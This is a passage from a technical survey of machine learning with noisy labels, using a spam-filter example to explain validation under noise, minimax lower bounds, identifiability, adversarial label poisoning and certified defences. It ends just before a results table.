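The small validation sets fail first at 80 per cent noise, where any difference in clean accuracy shrinks to a ninth of its size on noisy labels. A snapshot that is nine points better on clean labels is only one point better on noisy ones, and with 500 labels the standard error of each noisy accuracy is about 1.7 points.

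Label Wave, from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), needs no held-out labels, which leaves more data for training. It counts how many predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next, and stops training when this number reaches its first low point. In these runs it did about as well as early stopping with 5,000 noisy validation labels.

Under pairwise noise, where the ranking guarantee no longer applies, using 1,000 noisy validation labels lost an average of 0.7 points on MNIST and 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST, while Label Wave lost 0.9 and 1.7. Baygorrea and Gomes used one small architecture and artificial noise in all their tests, so these figures extend the earlier results only a little.

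### Where noisy validation breaks down

Results on medical images are less reassuring. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained networks with cross-entropy and ten methods designed for noisy labels. They compared the highest test accuracy at any epoch with the test accuracy at the epoch where noisy validation accuracy was highest. The table shows some results for 50 per cent non-uniform noise. BloodMNIST contains microscope images of blood cells, and PathMNIST contains images of tissue from bowel cancer. T-Revision estimates the transition matrix without anchor points.

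| Dataset | Method | Best epoch | Epoch chosen with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | Cross-entropy | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| BloodMNIST | Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.8 | 76.2 |
| BloodMNIST | T-Revision | 79.8 | 62.4 |
| PathMNIST | Cross-entropy | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| PathMNIST | Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| PathMNIST | T-Revision | 74.1 | 63.4 |

The best epoch is an optimistic benchmark because it is chosen using the test labels. The figures are also inconsistent in a few cases, where the chosen epoch has a higher accuracy than the "best" one, which is impossible within a single run. Still, losses of 10 to 17 points are too large to attribute confidently to these problems.

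This noise comes close to changing the most probable label. Ma and colleagues generated wrong labels from another network's predictions, so an image resembling one other class usually received that class as its wrong label. At a noise rate of 50 per cent, the true label has a probability of about one half, and the most likely wrong label can come close to that. Confusing the two classes then adds almost nothing to the noisy risk, so noisy validation can barely detect the mistake. At a rate of 90 per cent, noisy validation selected very poor snapshots. The one it chose for cross-entropy on BloodMNIST classified 2.8 per cent of test images correctly, far worse than guessing.

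Toner and Storkey raised the noise rate in steps to locate more exactly where noisy validation stops matching clean validation. On MNIST, they put nine of the digits into groups of three and moved labels within each group. Two digits in each group had an error rate of ρ, and the third had a rate of 2ρ, split equally between the other two labels. The third digit's correct label therefore has probability 1 − 2ρ, and each of its wrong labels has probability ρ. These probabilities are equal at ρ = 1/3, and beyond that the noise is no longer class-preserving. Clean and noisy validation gave almost identical results up to a rate of about 0.33 and then immediately diverged, as in the Fashion-MNIST test described earlier.

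The upper bounds become infinite when the most likely wrong label becomes as probable as the right one. This happens for the third bound when 1 − ρ − ρ_hi reaches zero, and for the first bound, with two classes, when the maximum noise rate reaches one half.

The 60 per cent noise rate that Toner and Storkey give for their asymmetric CIFAR-100 data doesn't fit this threshold. At that rate, a wrong label would be the most common one in every class. Some of their networks were more than 70 per cent accurate on clean labels, so the true rate was probably lower.

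### What a ceiling can certify

A designer who knows the noise rates can use these bounds to decide whether a classifier is safe to deploy. For example, if pairwise noise is again 40 per cent, a perfect filter would have a noisy accuracy of 60 per cent. If a filter with several folders reaches 58 per cent and the data are separable, the two-point shortfall means that its clean error rate is between 2/0.6 and 2/0.2 per cent, or 3.3 and 10 per cent. If an error rate of 10 per cent is acceptable, the designer can deploy the filter without testing it on clean labels.

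Comparing two filters is harder. A second filter with a noisy accuracy of 55 per cent has a clean error rate between 8.3 and 25 per cent. This range overlaps the first filter's, so either filter could be better. The bound would show that the first was better only if the second's noisy accuracy were below 54 per cent, a shortfall more than three times the first filter's.

The bounds also don't predict how well a particular training method will do. For a given best clean risk, the first bound depends only on the noise rates, so it would be the same for cross-entropy and T-Revision on BloodMNIST if their best snapshots were equally good. Yet noisy validation lowered the score of only one of them, by 17 points. The noise rates may also be uncertain, and the highest rate matters most in the first bound. If one kind of message has a rate of 0.49 instead of 0.40, that bound rises from 5r to 50r.

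A few clean labels can show which of two filters is more accurate when the bounds do not. With two classes, exactly one filter is right whenever they disagree, so the designer needs clean labels only for those messages. If one filter is right on 60 per cent of 200 such messages, its share is almost three standard errors above the 50 per cent expected if the filters were equally accurate.

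## What no method can recover from noisy labels alone

The bounds in the previous section apply to choosing the classifier with the lowest noisy risk. Another method might do better with the same labels, but there is a limit to what any method can achieve. As with the error rates that noisy data could not identify, two different populations can produce exactly the same noisy data. If the best classifier for one is poor for the other, no method can do well on both, however much data it has.

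### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the mail includes prize offers that all look alike to the filter, and users report exactly half of them as spam. This could happen because every offer is a scam and users miss half of them, or because every offer is genuine and users wrongly report half. A filter that flags the offers is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. In both cases, each recorded label is equally likely to be "spam" or "not spam", so collecting more labels can't show which case is true.

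Milder noise can have the same effect if the true labels are uncertain. Suppose that in the first world 60 per cent of the offers are scams and users miss one scam in six. In the second, 40 per cent are scams and users wrongly report one genuine offer in six. Users then report half the offers as spam in both worlds, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. But the filter should flag the offers in the first world and pass them in the second. In each world, the right decision misclassifies 40 per cent of offers and the wrong one 60 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points.

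Let q be the probability that a learning method, given the recorded labels, decides to flag the offers. The data are the same in both worlds, so q is too. The expected loss is 0.2(1 − q) in the first world and 0.2q in the second. These add up to 0.2, so the method's expected loss is at least 0.1 in at least one world. This is a minimax lower bound, which means that every method has at least this expected loss on at least one of the problems it might face. Diochnos calls the technique the method of induced distributions and applies it to an adversary who can alter messages as well as labels.

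In both worlds users mislabel 10 per cent of the offers, and the lowest excess error over the best classifier that any method can guarantee is also 10 percentage points. The two figures are equal in every pair of worlds of this kind. If the true spam probability is 1/2 + w, users must mislabel a share w of the messages to bring the proportion labelled spam down to one half. The wrong decision then adds 2w to the error rate, and no method can guarantee an increase smaller than w.

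### A cost proportional to the noise

Im and Grigas use such a pair to prove a lower bound for two classes. The error rates may depend on both the input and the class, but ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) must be at most some constant ρ < 1 at every input. For every sample size and every method, the expected excess clean risk is then at least ρ/16 on some problem.

Their construction adds two other kinds of message to the ambiguous one. In the table's example, ρ = 1/3 and users label both added kinds perfectly.

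| Kind of message | Share of mail | Truly spam, first world | Truly spam, second world | Recorded as spam in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands for bank details | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prize offers | 75% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Personal letters | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The demands and the letters are anchor points. If the noise were uniform, a designer could learn both error rates from them, but here the designer can learn only how carefully users label demands and letters. A designer who applied those error rates to the prize offers would conclude that there was no noise.

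With the constant 1/16, the lower bound on excess error in this example is 2.1 percentage points, while the argument above gives 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5 points. The bound is looser because its proof uses a general inequality for telling distributions apart, which is weaker than the fact that the two error probabilities add up to one.

Im and Grigas state that the lower bound holds even under a margin assumption, which limits how many inputs have nearly even odds. The share of inputs with p(x) within ξ of one half, but not exactly there, must be at most Mξ^α for some constants M and α. This part of the result is weaker than it sounds, because M has to grow as ρ falls. With α = 1, M must be at least 7.5 in the example above. If ρ falls to 0.1, M must be at least 28.5, because p(x) is then even closer to one half for three quarters of the mail. If M is fixed in advance, the construction must use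 fewer ambiguous messages as ρ falls, and the lower bound it proves shrinks faster than ρ.

Their upper bound concerns plain empirical risk minimisation. With high probability, the classifier trained on noisy labels has a clean risk at most

3Cρ + a sampling term

above that of the classifier trained on an equally large clean sample. C is the most that changing a label can change the loss, which is 1 for the 0-1 loss. The sampling term vanishes as the sample grows. The bound covers any hypothesis class in which empirical risks converge to true ones, but it is vacuous for the 0-1 loss from ρ = 1/3. Even if users mislabel only 5 per cent of each class, ρ is 0.1 and the bound allows a loss of 30 points.

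Counting the wrong labels directly gives a better limit. A wrong label changes the 0-1 loss on one message by at most 1, so if a share w of all labels is wrong, no classifier's noisy risk differs from its clean risk by more than w. At worst, the noisy labels understate the noisy minimiser's risk by w and overstate the clean minimiser's risk by w. With unlimited data, the excess risk is therefore at most 2w, or 10 points when 5 per cent of labels are wrong. In the two-region example w is 0.29, so the limit is 0.58, while the true excess is 0.20. In the prize-offer example, any method that never randomises has an excess risk of the full 20 points in one of the two worlds, so 2w is the best possible limit for such methods.

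### Relative signal strength

The amount of noise is a crude guide to its cost, since 10 per cent of wrong labels may change no decision at all. Zhu and colleagues instead measure what the noise does at each input. For two classes, the relative signal strength at x is

(p̃(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2),

or zero if the ratio is negative. The strength is therefore zero wherever the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers disagree, and also where the recorded labels are evenly split but the true ones are not, as with the prize offers. On separable data with equal error rates for both classes, it equals 1 − 2ρ(x), the weight that an error receives in the noisy risk. It can exceed 1: if 55 per cent of some kind of message is spam and users report 90 per cent of it, the strength is 0.4/0.05 = 8. Those labels exaggerate the true odds, which makes the right decision easier to learn.

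With more than two classes, the strength is the smallest of a set of ratios, one for each class. Each ratio is the lead of the most probable recorded label over that class, divided by the lead of the most probable true label over it. In a three-class example from Zhu and colleagues, the true probabilities are 0, 1 and 0, and the recorded ones are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second class leads the first by 0.3 and the third by 0.5 on the recorded labels, and leads both by 1 on the true ones, so the strength is 0.3.

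Standard measures of distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be misleading here. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. One kind of noise changes them to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and another to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The second result has a much smaller divergence from the true probabilities (0.03 against 0.32). Yet its signal strength is slightly lower (0.67 against 0.69), because the noise narrows the most probable class's lead over the second most probable class.

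Now consider all problems in which the strength exceeds κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that every method has, on at least one of these problems, an expected excess clean risk of at least

ε(c − 1)/c + a constant × 1/(κ√n),

where n is the number of examples. They also prove that plain empirical risk minimisation on the noisy labels has an excess risk of at most

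ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

up to constants and logarithms, where V is a version of the VC dimension for several classes. The upper bound requires the hypothesis class to contain the noisy Bayes classifier.

The first term of the lower bound comes from extending the two-worlds argument to c worlds. A share ε of the mail always receives the same recorded label, while its true class could be any of the c. A method can only guess the class of this mail, and the guess is wrong with probability (c − 1)/c. If 10 per cent of mail is like this and there are two classes, no method can guarantee a loss below 5 points, while the loss of plain risk minimisation is at most 10 points with unlimited data. The second term is the usual sampling error divided by κ, so halving κ quadruples the data needed.

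More data helps where the strength is low but positive, so Zhu and colleagues add a version of the bound that assumes the share of inputs with strength at most κ is no more than ε plus a multiple of κ^α. The permanent term then covers only inputs of zero strength. The rest of the bound falls as n^(−α/(2+2α)), so with α = 1, halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

All these upper bounds follow from an inequality that holds for any classifier f. Its excess clean risk is at most

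(share of inputs with strength at most κ) + (excess noisy risk of f)/κ,

for whichever κ gives the lowest total. In the two-region example, the strength is 0.1 in region A and 0.9 in region B. A perfect classifier has a noisy risk of 0.29 and f₂ has one of 0.33, so the excess noisy risk of f₂ is 0.04. Setting κ just below 0.1 makes the first term zero and the second 0.04/0.1, for a limit of 0.40. This is exactly the clean risk of f₂, whereas the best of the earlier bounds gave 0.73. The inequality is exact here because f₂ makes all its mistakes where the strength is lowest. For f₁, which errs only in region B, it gives 0.80 when the true risk is 0.20. A designer also needs to know the lowest possible noisy risk, which is hard to establish from a restricted set of classifiers.

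### Whether ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

In both papers the bounds nearly match, and both conclude that, without further assumptions, no method does much better than plain risk minimisation. Zhu and colleagues put this conclusion in their title, *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*. It is correct for the worst case over problems with no known structure, but a designer often knows something about the noise.

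If uniform noise has rates ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, mail with a spam probability of 0.7 has a recorded spam probability of 0.45, so its signal strength is zero. If such mail makes up 20 per cent of the total, a filter that ignores the noise passes all of it, and its error rate is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 8 percentage points, above the best possible. With unlimited data, a designer who knows the rates can avoid these extra errors by correcting the loss function or lowering the threshold to 0.35. The lower bound still holds because it also covers cases with the same recorded labels in which this mail is mostly legitimate, which a designer who knows the rates can rule out.

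The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues also does not apply when the hypothesis class lacks the noisy Bayes classifier. Plain risk minimisation picks the worse of f₁ and f₂, even though the signal strength is positive everywhere.

Ignoring the noise is sometimes safe. The first section's conditions on the transition matrix (diagonal dominance for separable data, symmetry at each input for all data) keep the strength above zero everywhere, so the permanent term vanishes. Under symmetric uniform noise, the strength is 1 − cρ/(c − 1) at every input. For ten classes, it is still 0.11 when 80 per cent of labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, and its average accuracy fell from 99.0 per cent with clean labels to 91.3 per cent at 80 per cent noise and 84.9 per cent at 85 per cent noise. At 90 per cent noise, where the strength reaches zero, accuracy dropped to 9.1 per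 cent.

### The CIFAR-N experiment

Large networks trained directly on noisy labels tend to memorise them, so Zhu and colleagues recommend ignoring the noise only in the last step, when fitting a classifier to features learned without the labels. They took image features from DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, and fitted a logistic regression to the noisy human labels of CIFAR-N, choosing its settings by cross-validation on the same labels. The table compares this with ProMix and DivideMix, more elaborate methods that try to use the examples that seem correctly labelled. The "worst" labels keep a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40 per cent of them are wrong. The figures are percentage accuracy on clean test labels.

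| Method | CIFAR-10, majority vote | CIFAR-10, worst labels | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression on raw pixels | 40.7 | 38.4 | 16.6 |
| Logistic regression on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.8 | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Logistic regression on DINOv2 features | 98.7 | 95.7 | 83.2 |
| The same, trained on clean labels | 99.3 | 99.3 | 92.9 |

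The simple method beat the published ones in most columns, but mainly because of the features it used. With features learned from the CIFAR images alone, it did much worse than both competing methods. The last row shows that the noise still lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and almost 10 on CIFAR-100.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues run a fairer test of ignoring the noise, keeping the DINOv2 features and changing only how the classifier handles noise. The sigmoid loss reached 96.7 per cent on the worst CIFAR-10 labels, a point more than cross-entropy, and mean absolute error beat cross-entropy by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the other CIFAR-10 labels. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy beat all four alternatives by 0.3 to 1.1 points. So with good features, how the classifier handled noise made little difference. But none of the alternatives used known error rates, and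 theory predicts a clear gain from using them.

Keeping the features fixed made more difference. Logistic regression on features from a smaller version of DINOv2 reached 91.1 per cent accuracy when trained on the worst labels. When Zhu and colleagues then trained the whole network on those labels, accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent. The same extra training on clean labels raised accuracy from 96.1 to 98.2 per cent.

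They also estimated the signal strength by fitting one classifier to clean labels and another to the worst labels. The strength appeared to be zero for no more than about 4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, which is consistent with the loss of 3.5 points. A designer with only noisy labels could not have made this estimate. In a separate test with artificial instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy was 98.2 per cent at a noise rate of 30 per cent, 93.4 at 40 and 74.7 at 50. Good features therefore do not keep accuracy high once the noise changes the most probable label for many images.

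### Information that tells the worlds apart

The lower bounds apply only to a learner with one noisy label per message and no other information. The most direct remedy is to get some clean labels. If an expert checked 101 of the prize offers and the designer followed the majority of the expert's labels, the decision would be right about 98 per cent of the time in either world. Checking bank demands or personal letters would not help, because they are the same in both worlds.

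If the kinds of message are not known in advance, the designer has to estimate ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) as functions of the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* shows how much harder this is than estimating two constants. Under uniform noise, quadrupling the number of checked labels halves the error in the estimated rates. Under non-uniform noise, the guaranteed rate of improvement depends on the number of features and on how smooth and complex the functions are. With ten features, a smoothness of 2 and a complexity of 2, halving the error bound takes about nine billion times as many labels, though actual estimates may improve much faster.

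The same paper proves a more encouraging result when uncertain cases can be sent to experts. If the checked sample is large enough to identify those cases reliably, the upper bound on the final classifier's excess risk shrinks as fast as it would with clean labels, and the share of messages sent to experts tends to zero.

Confidence scores can also help. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, show that a learner given a score for each recorded label can approximately estimate the transition probabilities at each input and use them for forward correction. If the score is the probability that the label is right, it distinguishes the two worlds. In the first world, a "spam" label on a prize offer is always right and a "not spam" label is right 80 per cent of the time, while in the second these figures are reversed. But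 the scores must be accurate, and a learner cannot check this from the recorded labels alone.

Annotators can replace the expert if enough of them label each message. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022) proves that three independent noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix at each input. To see why two are not enough, suppose several users judge each prize offer independently, with the same error rates as before.

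| Users who report the offer | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| One of two | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| None of two | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Three of three | 34.7% | 40.3% |
| Two of three | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| One of three | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| None of three | 40.3% | 34.7% |

With two users, both worlds still produce the same data. With three, a split vote usually goes in favour of "spam" in the first world and against it in the second. If three users each judged 40 offers, comparing how many splits went each way would identify the right world about 98 per cent of the time. In this example, 120 noisy labels are therefore about as informative as 101 clean ones.

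The theorem requires informative labels, which *InstanT* (2023) defines as labels whose transition matrix at that input has full rank. For two classes, this means only that users do not report spam and legitimate mail at the same rate. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops this condition and concludes that c classes require 2c − 1 labels per item, or 3 for two classes and 19 for ten. Both results assume that annotators err independently. If a convincing scam fools all three users, the extra labels add no information. Three labels on a single message also reveal very little, so in practice the designer must pool messages that are likely to have the same error rates.

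The last remedy is an assumption about structure. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) treats the true class as one of the causes of the input, so that the distribution of inputs within each class helps to identify the noise. If scams and genuine offers differed slightly in wording, even unlabelled offers would fall into two groups. Users would mostly report the larger group in the first world and mostly leave it alone in the second. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* likewise finds that disentangled features, which separate the factors that vary between inputs, make identification easier. Such assumptions cannot be tested on the noisy data, however, and checking a few dozen prize offers may be easier than finding an outside reason to believe the assumptions.

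## When an adversary chooses which labels are wrong

So far the wrong labels have mostly come from carelessness. But a spammer can also open accounts with the mail service and falsify labels, by pressing the "report spam" button or leaving it alone, to get more spam through the filter. The damage depends less on how many labels the spammer falsifies than on how freely the spammer can choose which ones to falsify.

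Diochnos distinguishes noise, where an adversary can alter only a random selection of examples, from poisoning, where the adversary chooses which examples to alter, within a fixed budget. The table lists four models, roughly in order of the adversary's power.

| Model | Which messages are at risk | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Massart noise | Each message, with its own probability ρ(x), never above a cap ρ_max < 1/2 | The label flips |
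| Malicious classification noise | Each message, with the same probability ρ_max < 1/2 | The adversary flips the label or leaves it alone |
| Label poisoning | Any messages the adversary picks, up to a share b of the sample | The adversary flips the label |
| Malicious noise | Each message, with the same probability ρ | The adversary may replace the message, its label or both |

Massart noise is the non-uniform noise of the earlier sections with its rate capped at ρ_max. The second model describes a spammer whose accounts receive a random share ρ_max of the mail to label. If the spammer looks only at the current message when deciding whether to flip its label, the result is Massart noise. Flipping a fraction ρ(x)/ρ_max of the labels the spammer controls at x gives an overall error rate of ρ(x). A spammer who also uses earlier messages can make the labels depend on one another, which Massart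 noise does not allow.

### Declining to flip does not help the adversary

Suppose the spammer's accounts label a random 40 per cent of the mail. If they reversed every label, the noise would be symmetric and uniform, and Angluin and Laird's bound would give a sufficient sample size. Sloan proved that the same sample size is still enough for empirical risk minimisation over a finite class that contains the true rule, even if the spammer reverses only some labels, which can concentrate the errors on particular messages. The proof, as Diochnos presents it, starts from the sample in which the accounts reverse every label and works back to the one in which they reverse only some.

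1. Imagine that the adversary uses every opportunity to flip. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rule then has fewer disagreements with the sample than any bad rule, meaning one with a clean risk of at least ε.
2. Now restore, one at a time, the labels that the adversary in fact left alone. The true rule disagreed with each flipped label and agrees with the restored one, so it loses one disagreement each time.
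3. A bad rule that is right about that message also loses one disagreement. A bad rule that is wrong about it gains one.
4. The true rule's lead over each bad rule therefore stays the same or grows by two, so the minimiser is never a bad rule.

Suppose, for example, that 400 labels are flipped in a sample of 1,000 messages. The true rule disagrees with those 400 labels. A second rule that is wrong about 100 messages, 40 of which have flipped labels, disagrees with 420 labels. These are the other 360 flipped labels and the 60 correct labels on messages it gets wrong. If the spammer leaves the 40 labels unflipped, the true rule disagrees with 360 labels and the second rule with 460, so the true rule's lead grows from 20 to 100. If the spammer instead leaves unflipped 40 labels on messages that both rules classify correctly, the counts are 360 and 380, and the lead is still 20.

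The argument holds however the adversary chooses which labels are wrong, even if the adversary sees the whole sample first. With 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the 212,000 examples from the earlier calculation are enough if the spammer controls at most 40 per cent of the labels. Diochnos finds the word "malicious" a little paradoxical here, because this adversary generally produces fewer wrong labels than random noise at the same rate.

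### When no rule in the class is perfect

The second step fails if the best available rule makes mistakes, because correcting a wrong label can then add to that rule's errors. With a cap of 0.45, the adversary can reproduce the two-region example, where the clean risk is 0.20 for f₁ and 0.40 for f₂.

If the adversary flipped labels at every opportunity, the noisy risks would be 0.47 for f₁ and 0.49 for f₂, which ranks them correctly. Suppose the adversary instead declines eight out of nine opportunities in region B, reducing the error rate there to 0.05. The labels this restores make up 16 per cent of all mail. f₂ classifies all of those messages correctly, so its noisy risk falls by 0.16 to 0.33. f₁ classifies only half of them correctly, so its gains and losses cancel and its noisy risk stays at 0.47. The worse classifier now has the lower noisy risk, even though more of the labels are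 correct.

Adding a perfect classifier to the class would again prevent this, because Sloan's theorem would then apply.

### Poisoning with a budget

An adversary who can choose which messages to mislabel does far more harm than random mislabelling, even if the class contains the true rule. Diochnos shows this for rules that depend only on how many features of some kind, such as suspicious words, a message contains. For these rules, taking the majority label at each count gives the rule with the lowest risk on the noisy labels.

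Suppose messages with certain counts make up 10 per cent of a sample of 100,000. The adversary flips just over half of the labels at each of these counts, slightly more than 5,000 in total. The majority label at each of these counts is now wrong, so the filter misclassifies all such messages. In general, an adversary with a budget slightly above ε/2 can force a clean risk of at least ε.

The construction needs many features, so that no single count holds much of the mail. With a budget of ε/2 + ξ, the largest count must hold less than 2ξ, or adding the last count needed to reach ε could put the adversary over budget. For ε = 0.1 and a budget of 6 per cent, that limit is 2 per cent. Diochnos assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, and under that assumption about 1,600 features are enough. The sample must also be large enough to include every chosen count.

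Under malicious classification noise, even a spammer who controls 45 per cent of the labels could not do this. Chance decides which labels the spammer controls, so in a large sample the spammer can reverse only about 45 per cent of the labels at any given count, and the majority stays correct. The poisoner needs far fewer labels because all of them can be used on the targeted messages.

The attack is close to the worst possible for empirical risk minimisation. The counting argument in the previous section shows that wrong labels on a share b of the sample can add at most 2b to the risk, apart from sampling error. Switching to another learning method would not remove the problem, because if the adversary flips exactly half of the labels at the chosen counts, no method can identify the true class, as with the evenly split prize offers.

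### Inventing messages as well as labels

In the last model, the spammer's accounts can submit made-up messages. Chance again decides which examples the spammer controls, but the spammer can replace the whole example. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee a clean risk below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. For ε = 0.1, that rate is about 9.1 per cent.

The proof, which Diochnos adapts to a single stream of examples, needs only two kinds of message. Suppose personal letters, which are always legitimate, make up 90 per cent of the mail, and prize offers make up the other 10 per cent. The offers are all spam in one scenario and all genuine in the other. Whenever the spammer controls an example, they submit a prize offer with the wrong label. At a noise rate of ρ, the learner sees a correctly labelled offer with probability 0.1(1 − ρ) and a wrongly labelled one with probability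 ρ. These probabilities are equal when ρ = 0.1/1.1.

| Example in the training data | First world (offers are spam) | Second world (offers are genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal letter, "not spam" | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Prize offer, "spam" | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Prize offer, "not spam" | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The training data are the same in both worlds, and a filter that classifies the offers correctly in one misclassifies them in the other, where its risk is at least 10 per cent. If the noise rate is higher, the spammer can make the extra examples ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the limit applies at higher rates too.

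A spammer who cannot choose which messages to control would need half of the offers' labels, and therefore half of all labels, to split the labels on offers evenly by flipping alone. Inventing offers reduces this to 9.1 per cent. The poisoner needs only about 5 per cent for the same error, because each flip removes a correct label from an offer and adds a wrong one, whereas an invented offer mostly replaces a personal letter. Neither of the last two models is therefore strictly more powerful, since the poisoner can choose which examples to corrupt but the spammer can rewrite the examples under his control.

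The limit falls as the designer demands a lower error. For example, the designer cannot guarantee less than 1 per cent error once the spammer controls about 0.99 per cent of the examples. If the noise affects only the labels, Sloan's theorem allows any accuracy at any noise rate below one half.

### Linear classifiers: enough data, too little time

Sloan's theorem covers the number of examples needed for learning, but not the computing time. These two requirements can differ greatly for linear classifiers, or halfspaces, which flag a message if a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold.

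The data requirements are moderate. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, recall that under Massart noise the sample size needed to come within ε of the lowest noisy risk grows roughly as 1/ε, unless the cap on the error rate is very close to one half. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise*, study a harder case, where the error rate can be arbitrarily close to one half on some inputs, provided such inputs are rare. A parameter α between 0 and 1 measures how rare they are, with larger values meaning rarer. The excess noisy risk of empirical risk minimisation falls roughly as n^(−1/(2−α)), where n is the sample size, so at α = 0.5 halving the excess risk takes about 2.8 times as much data. Hanneke and colleagues give a new algorithm that removes a logarithmic factor from this rate and matches the best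 known lower bound, settling a question that had been open for twenty years. Their result also assumes that the class contains the Bayes classifier.

Computing time is the harder constraint. If every label has the same error rate, an algorithm from the 1990s learns a linear rule to any accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Under Massart noise, researchers had no efficient method with any useful guarantee until recently. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that they had not even known whether an efficient method could reach an error of 49 per cent when each label's error rate was capped at 1 per cent.

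Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first such algorithm. It reaches a noisy risk of at most ρ_max + ε, whatever the distribution of inputs. Take the threshold to be zero and let t be the weighted sum for a message. The loss is (1 − λ)|t| for a prediction that disagrees with the recorded label and −λ|t| for one that agrees, with λ set at about the cap. If a rule disagrees with the recorded label at x with probability e(x), its expected loss there is

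(e(x) − λ)|t|.

For the true rule, e(x) equals ρ(x), which is never above the cap, so its average loss is negative when λ is slightly above the cap. The rule that minimises the loss must therefore also have a negative average loss. This is possible only if there is some cut-off for |t| above which the rule disagrees with less than a share λ of the labels. The algorithm finds such a cut-off, accepts the rule's decisions on the messages above it, and starts again on the rest. The result is a list of linear rules, each for its own part of the mail. The algorithm has to repeat these steps because, as Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos also prove, minimising a convex loss once over all the mail can give a rule no better than guessing.

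The efficient algorithm's guarantee is weak when most labels are correct. Suppose 1 per cent of the mail is of a kind that users mislabel 40 per cent of the time, and they label everything else correctly. The true rule then has a noisy risk of 0.4 per cent. A learner with enough data and unlimited time can get arbitrarily close to that, but the efficient algorithm guarantees only a noisy risk of at most about 40 per cent.

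Later work suggests that this gap is hard to close. Some of the evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which use slightly inaccurate averages over the population, such as the share of reported messages that contain a certain word, and never look at single examples. The 2020 paper on near-optimal hardness showed that no efficient algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of the cap, and Nasser and Tiegel raised the limit to the cap itself. Their bound holds even if almost all labels are free of noise. It requires no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms. Almost all known learning algorithms can work this way, and the main exceptions use Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations.

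Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove a hardness result that applies to every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on an assumption about Learning with Errors. This is the problem of telling linear equations with a hidden solution and small random errors from equations with random answers, and the assumption is that solving it takes time close to exponential in the number of unknowns. The proof turns the equations into labelled examples. If there is a hidden solution, the labels follow a linear rule with Massart noise, and if there is none, they are almost unrelated to the inputs. A learner with an error well below the cap could therefore be used to tell which case holds. The result again does not rule out improving on the cap by a constant factor.

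The cryptographic result depends on the assumption that Learning with Errors has no fast algorithm, which was widely believed in 2022 but which nobody has proved. A fast algorithm would remove the support for this result, but it would not itself provide a better learner or affect the statistical query bounds.

The known hardness results are even stronger when an adversary may corrupt any labels up to a given share. Daniely showed in 2016 that efficient algorithms cannot do noticeably better than guessing, even when some linear rule fits almost all the labels. This result is also conditional, since it assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that random systems of XOR constraints are far from satisfiable.

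These results hold for any distribution of inputs, but the task is easier when the inputs are well behaved. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, an algorithm can learn linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre in polynomial time. For other linear rules, the best known algorithm takes about d^(log(1/ε)) time, which matches a statistical query lower bound.

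### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence gives each prediction a number r and guarantees that the prediction would stay the same if r or fewer training labels were changed. This guarantee is useful even to a designer who has only the poisoned labels, because if the spammer flipped at most r of them, the filter makes the same decision it would have made with the original labels.

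An early method, from *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), takes the consensus of linear classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, improved on it by splitting the training set into parts, training one classifier on each, and taking a vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "spam" and 300 "not spam", the adversary must change at least 200 votes to reverse the result, so any attack with fewer than 200 flips fails. Each classifier can be trained on few labels because they all use features learned without labels from all the images.

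The table shows their results. The last column gives the number of flips at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

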